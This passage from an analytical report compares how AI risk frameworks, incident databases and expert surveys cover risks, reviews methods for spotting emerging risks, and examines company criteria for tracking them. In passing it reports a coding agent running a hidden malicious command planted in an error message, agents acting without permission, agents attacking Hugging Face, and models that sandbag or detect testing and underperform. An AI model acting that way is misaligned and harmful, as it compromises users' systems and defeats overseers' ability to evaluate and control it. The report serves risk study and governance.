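| Loss of consensus reality | 16% | 0.4% | – | 4th–5th | – |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | No category | – | – | Bottom five |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% | Not comparable | – | Bottom five |

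A lack of capability or robustness is a common risk in frameworks, incidents and policy documents. Frameworks and policy documents both give little space to multi-agent risks and AI welfare. This doesn't independently confirm that the two risks are unimportant, because policymakers may consult those frameworks.

The evidence conflicts most on cyberattacks and weapons, which top the experts' concerns and appear in most frameworks but account for only six of the 988 incidents. Experts also rank power centralisation high, and an above-average share of frameworks mention it, but few policy documents do. If anyone is neglecting it, policymakers are more likely to be doing so than the people who compile catalogues.

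Frameworks and experts differ most clearly on competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities. Experts place both among the three most severe risks, but both rank only about twentieth by how often frameworks mention them.

### A simple gap ratio

A ratio makes these comparisons more exact. Let $m_i$ be the mention rate of subdomain $i$, and $s_i$ its share of some outside measure, such as incidents. The gap ratio is

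$$G_i = \frac{s_i}{m_i / \sum_j m_j}$$

The denominator is the subdomain's share of all mentions. The 24 mention rates add up to 844%, so fraud, with a rate of 37%, has 37/844, or 4.4%, of mentions. A ratio of 1 means that the frameworks mention a risk in proportion to its share of the outside measure, and a higher ratio means that they mention it less than that share would suggest.

The same calculation works for expert concern. Each expert could choose three risks, so dividing a risk's percentage by three gives its approximate share of all choices. (The true share is slightly higher if some experts chose fewer.)

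| Subdomain | Share of mentions | Share of incidents | Incident ratio | Share of concerns | Concern ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 4.4% | 19.5% | 4.5 | At most 7.2% | Under 1.7 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 7.1% | 0.6% | 0.09 | 8.9% | 1.3 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.2 | 7.2% | 3.8 |

Frameworks badly under-represent fraud relative to incidents, and they give cyberattacks and weapons about twelve times the coverage that incidents would justify. If expert concern is the measure instead, coverage of cyberattacks and weapons is about right, but loss of consensus reality gets roughly a quarter of the coverage it should. The choice of outside measure affects these results more than any refinement of the mention rate could.

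Some of these ratios are based on small counts, so a few errors could change them a lot. If the language model had mistakenly classified three cyberattacks as disinformation, correcting them would raise the incident ratio for cyberattacks and weapons by half, though it would still be far below 1. The ratio of 4.5 for fraud is harder to attribute to a few such errors. Still, frameworks needn't cover fraud in exact proportion to incidents, because a single well-written entry may cover hundreds of similar scams.

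### Rare catastrophes and unreported harms

The incident ratio is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because most of the expected harm comes from events that haven't happened. Suppose the experts are right that cyberattacks and weapons have a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Then there is a 79% chance that the database will contain no such catastrophe after five years. In that case, the incident ratio would still be close to zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that frameworks had exaggerated the danger.

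Past records are also weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe has the same probability $p$ every year, the chance of seeing none in the 11 years from 2015 to 2025 is $(1-p)^{11}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 24%, so 11 years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above about 24% at the usual 95% level. The experts' estimate is equivalent to less than 5% a year, which is consistent with this record. Assuming a constant probability makes the record look like stronger evidence about current risk than it is, since AI systems in 2015 could do far less than those of 2025.

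A ratio based on expert judgement avoids this problem but depends on estimates that nobody can yet check. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. On AI systems pursuing their own goals, for example, an average would represent neither the experts who considered the risk implausible with current designs nor those who thought it was unlikely but could become catastrophic very quickly.

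Unreported harms distort the ratio in another way. Let $r_i$ be the fraction of harmful events in a subdomain that reach the database, and $\bar r$ the fraction for all subdomains together. Then

$$G_i^{\text{observed}} = G_i^{\text{true}} \times \frac{r_i}{\bar r}$$

If one harmful event in 100 reaches the database overall, but only one in 10,000 cases of harmful overreliance does, the observed ratio for overreliance will be a hundred times too low. These fractions are made up, but overreliance is predictably undercounted compared with harms like fraud. A fraud victim knows that money is missing, while someone who gradually loses the ability to write without a chatbot may not notice, and has no particular event to report.

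Most socioeconomic harms are of this kind. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds no more than three reported incidents in the socioeconomic and environmental domain in any year. A race between developers also causes harm indirectly, which may make competitive dynamics nearly invisible in incident reports. If a company skips a safety test to beat a rival and its product then fails, the report will describe the failure, and the classifier will probably file it under lack of robustness. The low incident count for competitive dynamics is therefore almost no evidence that frameworks are right to leave the subject out.

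### Neglect or caution

The case that a risk is neglected is strongest when people who know the subject consider it serious, frameworks rarely mention it, and there is a good reason why incident reports would miss it. Competitive dynamics meets all three conditions. The main doubt concerns the expert ratings, because the high severity rating came from the 68 experts who claimed to know the subject, and the full panel did not place it among its top five concerns. Some frameworks also omit it because their scope is limited. Even so, an author covering AI risks in general would now need a good reason to leave it out.

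The evidence on multi-agent risks is more mixed. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of priorities for research on AI reliability and security, found that experts consistently ranked work on interactions between agents highly. It ranked topics by multiplying importance by tractability, so a high rank can reflect how feasible progress looks as well as how great the danger is. Some of the top topics also seem to have had only four raters. In the MIT survey, 109 people claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, more than in cyberattacks and weapons, but the risk was not among the five rated most severe. Those ratings came before agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack makes it harder to dismiss these risks as speculative, though one incident can't show how common they are.

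Caution about speculative risks is also reasonable, because nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and experts on a speculative danger have usually chosen to study it because they take it seriously. A framework's author may list only harms with documented cases so that auditors spend their time on problems they can verify. This choice is more likely in some documents than in others because of the two research traditions that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe. Someone trained in AI ethics who omits a hypothetical danger may be applying the same standard of evidence to every risk.

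Frameworks often include risks that have produced few incidents, which suggests that caution of this kind doesn't explain most omissions. Cyberattacks and weapons appear in 60% of frameworks despite only six recorded incidents, and AI systems pursuing their own goals appear in 49% despite at most eight. Both ideas have been familiar for decades, whereas few people wrote about groups of language-model agents before 2023. Unfamiliarity and narrow scope therefore seem to explain the low coverage of multi-agent risks better than a general policy of caution does, although some authors may have considered those risks and found the evidence too thin.

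The 3% mention rate for AI welfare shows neither that authors neglected the topic nor that they were being careful, because neither the incident reports nor the MIT survey gives a usable measure of its importance. Anyone defending either view has to argue directly about how likely AI sentience is.

This kind of comparison can miss a risk entirely, as it can with deskilling. The incident counts, the expert survey and the policy map all use the Repository's subdomains, so they can't reveal a risk that has no category there or is only a small part of a broad one. Experts rated "overreliance and unsafe use" as a whole, so their answers don't separate lost skills from the other problems in that subdomain. Another subdomain, loss of human agency, also mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" in its definition. Chalkidis and Søgaard could measure attention to deskilling separately only because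 they chose their own search terms.

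## Detecting new risks between editions

A keyword search like the one for deskilling can't find a risk that nobody has named yet. The search for unnamed risks has to start outside published frameworks, for example with users' complaints, imagined accidents, incident reports, expert opinion or tests of new models.

### Complaints on social media

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched for AI harms in 5.7 million posts on Reddit, a website made up of many thousands of discussion forums. The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026 and come from the 1,000 forums where the highest proportion of posts concerned AI harms. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, did most of the work:

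1. It picked out posts in which someone described a harm from AI or serious distress about one. About 575,000 passed, or one in ten.
2. It summarised each of these posts and extracted short concepts from the summary, such as "API token leaks".
3. It merged similar concepts in batches of 200, which left 43,000.
4. It arranged the 20,000 most common concepts into two levels of categories, without seeing any existing taxonomy.
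5. It returned to the posts and assigned each one to every category that clearly applied.

The researchers revised the instructions for these steps several times and checked samples of the output by hand. The computing cost about $3,500. The resulting taxonomy has 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Frustration with products is the largest category, with 45% of posts, followed by errors and fabrications (16%) and psychological distress (14%).

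Two researchers compared this taxonomy with the MIT Repository's. It fully covered 13 of the Repository's 24 subdomains, partly covered eight, including multi-agent risks, and missed three: power centralisation, environmental harm, and AI welfare. Some people had posted about those three, but too few to produce a category.

Rowe and colleagues also say the MIT taxonomy omits four harms: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, training on people's data without consent, extra work for staff when employers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Their own comparison suggests that only the last is a real gap, because they match the subcategories for the other three, at least partly, to MIT subdomains such as employment quality and the devaluation of human effort.

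About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, express grief over a lost companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller surges followed changes at Character.AI. Rowe and colleagues say their data showed the effect of these decisions within days, much sooner than a revised taxonomy could have.

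That speed is so far hypothetical. The researchers derived their categories in 2026 from all 18 months of posts, so nobody had a "grief" category to count in August 2025. A fair test would give the model only the posts available at the end of that month and see whether it produced that category. It might not, because the fourth step discards the 23,000 least common concepts, and a new harm is usually uncommon at first. Comparing each month's concepts with those of earlier months would probably work better than ranking them by total frequency.

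Some of the posts describe in detail how a harm happens. In one case, a coding agent read an error message containing a hidden malicious command and ran the command to "fix" the problem, which gave a hacker access to the user's computer. A developer could build a test from that description. Posts about agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026 as tools that can operate a computer became popular.

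#### How accurate the filter is

To check the first step, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. They judged 35 of the accepted posts relevant, so the model's precision, the share of accepted posts that were relevant, was 0.70. They found one relevant post among the rejected ones. The model had therefore accepted 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample, a recall of 0.97.

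The recall figure is too optimistic for the whole dataset. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, but the model rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If 2% of all the rejected posts were relevant, as in the sample, recall would be

$$\frac{0.70 \times 575{,}000}{0.70 \times 575{,}000 + 0.02 \times 5{,}100{,}000} \approx 0.80$$

One missed post in 50 is also very little evidence. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. This uncertainty hardly matters for a common complaint, but the filter could easily miss most posts about a rare one.

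The final sorting into categories is even less certain. When two researchers judged whether the labels on 60 posts were right, they agreed on only 72% of the posts. After resolving their disagreements, they judged 89% of the labels correct. A small monthly change in one category may therefore not be real.

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing. The researchers also selected forums by how much people discussed AI harms there in May and June 2026, so they were less likely to include forums where such discussion had already died down. This probably exaggerates the growth in complaints over the 18 months.

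### Generated scenarios

A language model can also generate accident scenarios before any accidents have happened. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) asked a model to describe up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm in each of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They instructed it to consider the agent itself, the people working with the agent, and the wider effects on organisations and society. The model produced 8,356 scenarios.

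The researchers then asked 45 workers from ten occupations to rate the plausibility of ten scenarios from their own line of work. The average rating was 4.03 out of 5, but all the workers in an occupation saw the same ten scenarios, so people checked only about 100 of the 8,356 scenarios.

To build a taxonomy, the researchers added 222 workplace incidents from public databases and 11 failures from an exercise in which people tried to make a group of agents misbehave. They matched each case to an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks and created new categories and subcategories for whatever didn't fit, much as the MIT Repository's team had done with published frameworks. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

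Its second-largest category is "capability erosion", with 21% of the generated scenarios. Most of these describe workers who stop questioning or checking what an agent produces. Scenario generation thus identified deskilling as a risk without relying on reports of it. However, La Malfa and colleagues warn that the percentages describe only their collection of scenarios. They don't measure how often workers lose skills.

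None of the 8,356 scenarios fell under "geopolitical and security risks", a category that exists only because of the real incidents. The omission is understandable, since a model prompted about a single accounting or nursing task is unlikely to generate scenarios about relations between states.

The model may also be better at applying familiar dangers to new settings than at discovering unfamiliar ones. The workers rated the scenarios 3.00 out of 5 for rarity, but a second language model that rated all of them gave an average of 1.28. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the second model recognised patterns from its training data. If so, much of what seemed new to the workers was already in the literature.

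### Incident reports

Incident databases record harms that people say have happened, so they are stronger evidence than invented scenarios. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort events into incidents and hazards. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards are particularly useful for early detection because they can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone.

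The AI Incident Database groups news stories about the same event into a single incident. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to figures from MIT's tracker in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Editors can classify an incident under one or more taxonomies, such as one for types of harm and another for technical causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the full database. Reasonable people may also classify the same incident differently.

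The choice of taxonomy affects which new risks an incident database can reveal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two car crashes, one in which the system failed to detect braking and another in which it failed to understand a stop sign. A taxonomy without enough detail could classify both as vehicle collisions with physical injuries. Such a taxonomy would also hide a new cause of a familiar harm. Developers have more detailed information about their own systems, and the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. These reports may eventually help identify new causes.

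A rise in reports about one kind of AI failure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because journalists may just have become interested in that kind of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA, which collects voluntary reports of aviation problems, says these reports can't be used to estimate the total number of problems or a stable trend.

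### A growing "other" category

As with the Repository's entries, a rising share of incidents that fit no category may mean that a category is missing. *The Agent Incident Registry* makes these incidents easy to find because it assigns its records to the risks on OWASP's list for AI agents and marks any that fall outside the list. Someone could count the marked records each month and read them whenever their share rose unusually high.

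Suppose that a database adds 500 records a month and that 4% of them normally fit nowhere. The expected number of misfits is 20, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 4.4$$

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off at 34 misfits. In a database that adds only 30 records a month, where about one misfit is normal, it would go off at five. A new risk would have to make up roughly one in eight of that month's records to set it off, so a small database should add up its misfits over several months.

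A large "other" category can also be a false alarm. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared thousands of incidents with OWASP's list for language-model applications and found that 2,394, over a third, didn't fit. Many involved facial recognition or hiring software with no language model. The researchers had collected anything that mentioned AI, so the mismatch came from their search, not a flaw in the list. A rising share of incidents outside a list is therefore informative only if the sources stay the same.

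The opposite error, putting a risk that has no proper category into an existing one, is harder to notice. La Malfa and colleagues had 26 workers classify 130 examples of workplace risks under three taxonomies, including the MIT Repository's. The workers could also choose "no good fit", but with each taxonomy they found a category at least 96% of the time. Under the MIT taxonomy, 52% of their choices were "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", a domain broad enough to hold almost anything, which kept the "no good fit" count low.

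The Reddit study seems to have the same problem. A precision of 0.70 implies that about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts did not describe AI harms, yet the "other" category holds fewer than 22,000. If the estimate is roughly right, about 150,000 irrelevant posts ended up in named categories, many of them probably under user frustration. Anyone who uses misfits as a signal should therefore also watch for broad categories that grow quickly and read a sample of their contents.

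### Expert horizon scanning

*Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for important developments that few people have noticed. A panel of experts usually runs the search and repeats it at intervals. Conservation scientists have run a well-known scan every year since 2009. Participants propose topics, score the combined list privately, then meet to discuss the leading candidates and score them again. They publish about 15 topics each year.

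In *Ten Years On* (2019), William Sutherland and colleagues checked what had become of the first 15 topics. Five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. That is a good record, although the same research community chose the topics and judged the results.

In 2019, University College London held a workshop on crimes that AI might make possible over the following 15 years. *AI-enabled Future Crime* (2020), by Matthew Caldwell and colleagues, describes how 31 people from universities, companies and government rated 20 possible crimes by harm, criminal profit, feasibility and difficulty of prevention. They rated impersonation with fake audio or video as the greatest concern. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which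 fraudsters impersonated colleagues. The group gave a similarly high rating to driverless vehicles used as weapons, which have not become a common threat. The 15 years are not over, so it is too early to judge the ratings fully.

One workshop also can't show how well repeated scans of AI risks would perform. Its participants considered only crime, so they had no reason to mention emotional dependence or deskilling. Similarly, a survey in which experts rate a fixed list of risks needs at least one open question to find risks outside the list.

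*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists, who noted that few people know both a particular danger and AI well enough to make useful estimates. Experts also struggle to give informed judgements without some data to start from. Language models that play the part of experts are cheaper, but research that Jackson and colleagues cite found them biased towards subjects that are well represented in their training data, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find something unfamiliar.

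More structured techniques make experts less dependent on inspiration. In a hazard and operability study, which Ziosi and colleagues describe, participants apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system. Someone who applied "more" to the contact between isolated AI agents would soon ask what might happen if the agents found a way to exchange messages. However, engineers developed such techniques for systems with clear boundaries, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to go through them all.

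### Reviews prompted by test results

A catalogue's maintainers can also decide in advance which test results will prompt a review. The workshop participants in Jackson and colleagues did not agree on how often to update models of AI risk, but most thought that important new evidence should prompt an update regardless of schedule. Such evidence could include the release of a much more capable model, a new evaluation result or a novel kind of attack. They were discussing quantitative estimates of risk, but the idea also applies to catalogue entries.

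Capability triggers work best if each entry records the assumptions behind it. An entry on biological weapons might assume that AI systems can't produce feasible laboratory protocols involving dangerous pathogens. The catalogue's maintainers would then choose a test of that ability, set a threshold and name someone to review the entry if a model crosses it. A trigger set at five on the UK AI Security Institute's scale for bacteriology protocols would have started a review in 2025, even though the name of the risk had not changed. The main advantage of capability triggers is that they catch familiar risks that get worse, which don't show up in an "other" category.

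The threshold for a review should be a fixed level. Ziosi and colleagues discuss the danger of measuring each new model against a moving baseline. If a review required a 20% improvement over the previous model, ten successive improvements of 15% would raise the score to about four times its original level without triggering a review.

False alarms are easier to reduce here than with the other methods, because testers can repeat a test. Suppose a catalogue has 24 triggers, each with a 5% chance of going off by mistake when a new model appears. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or about 71%. Requiring a trigger to go off twice reduces that to about 6%. Repetition doesn't help if the test itself is faulty, or if a model can detect that it is being tested and then performs below its ability.

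A capability trigger also requires somebody to have already thought of the danger and designed a test for it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, don't show up in a model's performance alone. No test score would have predicted how people would react when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

### Combining the methods

| Method | Speed | False alarms | What it tends to miss |
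|---|---|---|---|
| Social media analysis | Possibly within days of the first complaints | Many; 30% of accepted posts in the Reddit sample | Rare harms, harms to society as a whole, people who don't post |
| Generated scenarios | Can come before any harm | Unknown, since a plausible event may never happen | Unfamiliar dangers and those outside a single job |
| Incident reports | After a reported harm or near miss | Few for single events, more for apparent trends | Gradual or unreported harms, new causes of familiar harms |
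| Expert horizon scanning | Usually yearly, but can be years ahead | 3 of 15 topics in the first conservation scan | Subjects outside the experts' knowledge or instructions |
| Capability triggers | As soon as test results arrive | Few if testers repeat the test | Dangers without a test, harms that depend on people's reactions |

Any two of these methods would still miss some risks. Social media analysis found grief over AI companions but produced no category for power centralisation, which experts rank among their main concerns. The generated scenarios lacked the geopolitical risks found in incident reports but included deskilling, which those reports rarely capture. A capability trigger covers a known danger that suddenly becomes more serious.

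A small team could still use all five methods by running them at different intervals. It could check social media and incident reports every month, since a language model can do most of the reading cheaply. It would need to check capability triggers only when a new model comes out, and scenario generation is most useful when a new kind of product appears, such as agents that can operate a computer. The experts could meet once a year and use the results of the other methods as their data. They should also propose risks of their own, because they are the most likely to notice slow changes in society that no individual user would report.

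The three methods are less independent than they look because they all use language models, which sort the Reddit posts, write the workplace scenarios and classify many of the incidents. If those models all tend to interpret unfamiliar events as familiar ones, the three methods could miss the same risks. If each method missed half of all new risks and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss only one risk in eight, but shared failures would raise that fraction.

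People should therefore read some of the raw material themselves. If 1.5% of accepted Reddit posts are about grief over an AI companion, a random sample of 200 has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a harm that appears in one post in a thousand, the chance is only 18%. People should also sample the posts that the filter rejected, since posts about a harm that the model doesn't recognise will be among them.

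## Criteria for tracking an emerging risk

After finding a possible new risk, the people who maintain a catalogue must decide whether to add it. That decision matters most for lists that oblige somebody to act, such as those in developers' safety frameworks and regulations.

### Admission rules at AI companies and in the EU

The most explicit rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

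- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
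- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each one, OpenAI writes a threat model (an account of how the harm would come about), sets capability thresholds, and tests new frontier models against them. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

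A capability that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm can become a Research Category. The five Research Categories include sandbagging, autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and an internal advisory group periodically reviews the findings.

This edition dates from April 2025 and still seems to be current. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework and needed an approach beyond it. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

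Google DeepMind builds its list around Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of them. The latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* listed on the company's *Frontier safety* page is 3.1, from April 2026. According to its contents list, the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research and misalignment. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to monitor capabilities before they become critical. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed these levels but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

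Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set thresholds for weapons and for AI research. It also had a second tier, a list of capabilities that needed more investigation, including cyber operations. Version 3 replaced version 2.2 in February 2026.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. Speed and irreversibility count towards the decision, but a risk can qualify without them,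 which it can't under OpenAI's rules.

Companies have a lot of discretion in the search. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the code and with a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). It lists only the code's four named risks. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them, but a reader can't tell which or why.

### Manipulation and persuasion

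In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about much the same danger, five months apart.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 tracked four categories, including persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, explaining that many of the problems need societal solutions and that persuasion did not fit the criteria for a framework about severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

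Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to address manipulation through the terms of service instead, partly because manipulation is hard to test before release. Both points can be true, since a danger can grow while remaining hard to test.

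Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 that September. The category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations (iTnews, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*). Google DeepMind (2025) said the addition applied its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

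Google DeepMind (2026) later described the design of such a test. Researchers record each participant's attitude to a topic, then randomly assign participants to one of three groups. The first group has no AI, the second talks to a model that has not been explicitly instructed to steer them, and the third talks to a model that has. The researchers then measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour has changed. Manipulation is therefore measurable in principle, though changing attitudes in a study falls far short of changing an election result. Google DeepMind still calls the capability level "exploratory".

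By May 2026, OpenAI had put harmful manipulation back on one of its lists because the EU code requires it. The Frontier Governance Framework also has a much lower bar for severity, which a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses would meet. OpenAI's own bar is at least 20 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for money. Relisting manipulation has had limited practical effect so far. OpenAI has set no risk tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

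### How company frameworks make room for new risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

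Three of the criteria concern how a company chooses what to track:

| Company | Looks for unknown risks before release | Can incorporate new risks found after release | Justifies exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 10% | 0% | 0% |
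| NVIDIA | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI, Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta did best on incorporating new risks because it allows for new risk domains and commits to designing tests for new threat scenarios. However, its process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues point out that this threshold could miss harmful capabilities at a lower level.

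OpenAI scored highest on justifying exclusions, with only 50%. It publishes its criteria but doesn't explain how each excluded risk fails them. For example, OpenAI's explanation for excluding persuasion suggests that severity was the problem, but OpenAI doesn't state which of the five criteria persuasion failed.

The 2023 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described its risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new ones. The current edition allows for updates when OpenAI learns something important, but it no longer includes that workstream.

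These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scores also involve judgement. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write G42's framework, and the researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, not version 3. But raising a few scores wouldn't change the finding that most companies have no published process for adding new risks to their lists.

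The ratings give companies little reason to create one. The mechanism for incorporating new risks is half of a criterion that makes up 10% of a group, which is half of one of four equal dimensions. Its share of the total score is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.6\%$$

A company could go from nothing to perfection on this item and gain less than one point out of 100.

### Guidance from outside AI

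The International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based organisation that studies how institutions handle risk, published *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* in 2015. The guidelines define emerging risks as either new risks or familiar risks in new conditions. Their process has five steps: look for early signs, develop scenarios, work out possible responses, carry out the chosen strategy, and review how the risk has developed. One person or team coordinates all five.

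The council doesn't require a probability estimate before a risk gets attention. In earlier work it identified 12 factors that help risks emerge or grow, including scientific unknowns, the loss of safety margins, perverse incentives, and differences in how vulnerable people are. A maintainer can look for these factors before there are enough cases to calculate a rate. But almost any new technology will have several of them, so they are better for deciding what to investigate than what to regulate.

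OWASP has a more concrete solution to the shortage of data. Its best-known list, the Top 10 for web applications, is separate from its AI lists. For the 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight categories from test data on many applications and two from a survey of practitioners. It explained that data describe the past, because researchers first have to discover a weakness and work out how to test for it, and toolmakers then have to add the test. Years may pass before anyone can measure the weakness reliably across many applications.

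Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting an address the attacker chooses, came first in that survey. It was relatively uncommon in the data, but OWASP put it tenth on the list.

An AI catalogue could reserve a fixed number of places for risks that specialists, when surveyed, consider urgent but can't yet document. Fixing the number would force the specialists to choose and limit the damage if they are wrong. Surveys have biases, however. Respondents may vote for whatever was in the news that month, and a survey of security engineers is unlikely to produce a category for harms related to grief.

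### What each criterion leaves out

Requiring that a risk be measurable excludes risks that nobody knows how to test. The requirement is reasonable because a threshold can't trigger anything without a test, but it can become circular if companies build tests mainly for the risks they already track. Cohere left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework partly because studies of their likelihood lacked mature methods. OpenAI's Research Categories partly address this problem by committing the company to developing the missing tests.

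Measurability is also a matter of degree. OpenAI can't test whether a model would cause an epidemic, so it tests how well the model helps with five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. Deciding whether such a proxy is good enough takes judgement. The EU code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. A company could therefore call a risk unmeasurable without having tried hard to measure it.

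Depending on its wording, a "net new" rule can exclude an old risk that AI has made worse. OpenAI's version is fairly inclusive because it counts a familiar crime if AI makes it possible at a new scale or for a much lower cost. A stricter version would exclude fraud altogether, since fraud existed before AI.

The choice of baseline matters even more. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, comparing its models with the tools of about 2021. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. If five companies release models that can each give the same dangerous help, none is unique, so Meta's rule wouldn't require any of them to act, even though the world has become more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards tied to competitors can decline together. The opposing argument is that a company that holds back when its rivals don't may lose business without making anyone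 safer.

Together, the severity and speed criteria exclude harms that build up slowly. If a billion people used chatbots and emotional dependence contributed to the deaths of five in every million each year (both numbers are invented), the 5,000 annual deaths would be enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The risk would probably still fail the last criterion, because the deaths would occur one at a time and OpenAI could change the product once it noticed them. Excluding such a risk is sensible if somebody is counting the deaths, but otherwise the harm can go on for years before anyone uses the available remedy.

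Plausibility is the weakest criterion for tracking an emerging risk. Each step in a pathway to harm may sound believable, but if there are five steps, each with a one in ten chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole pathway has a one in 100,000 chance. A catalogue that uses plausibility as its only criterion will fill up with improbable scenarios.

Some maintainers instead add a risk only when there is evidence that it has already caused harm. This keeps out speculation, but it comes too late for harms that can't be undone. For example, a list that requires two documented incidents would not include engineered pandemics in time to help prevent the first one. OpenAI recognises this problem and accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. Waiting for evidence does much less damage when the harm is recoverable, such as when a chatbot quotes the wrong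 refund policy.

### Strict and lenient admission

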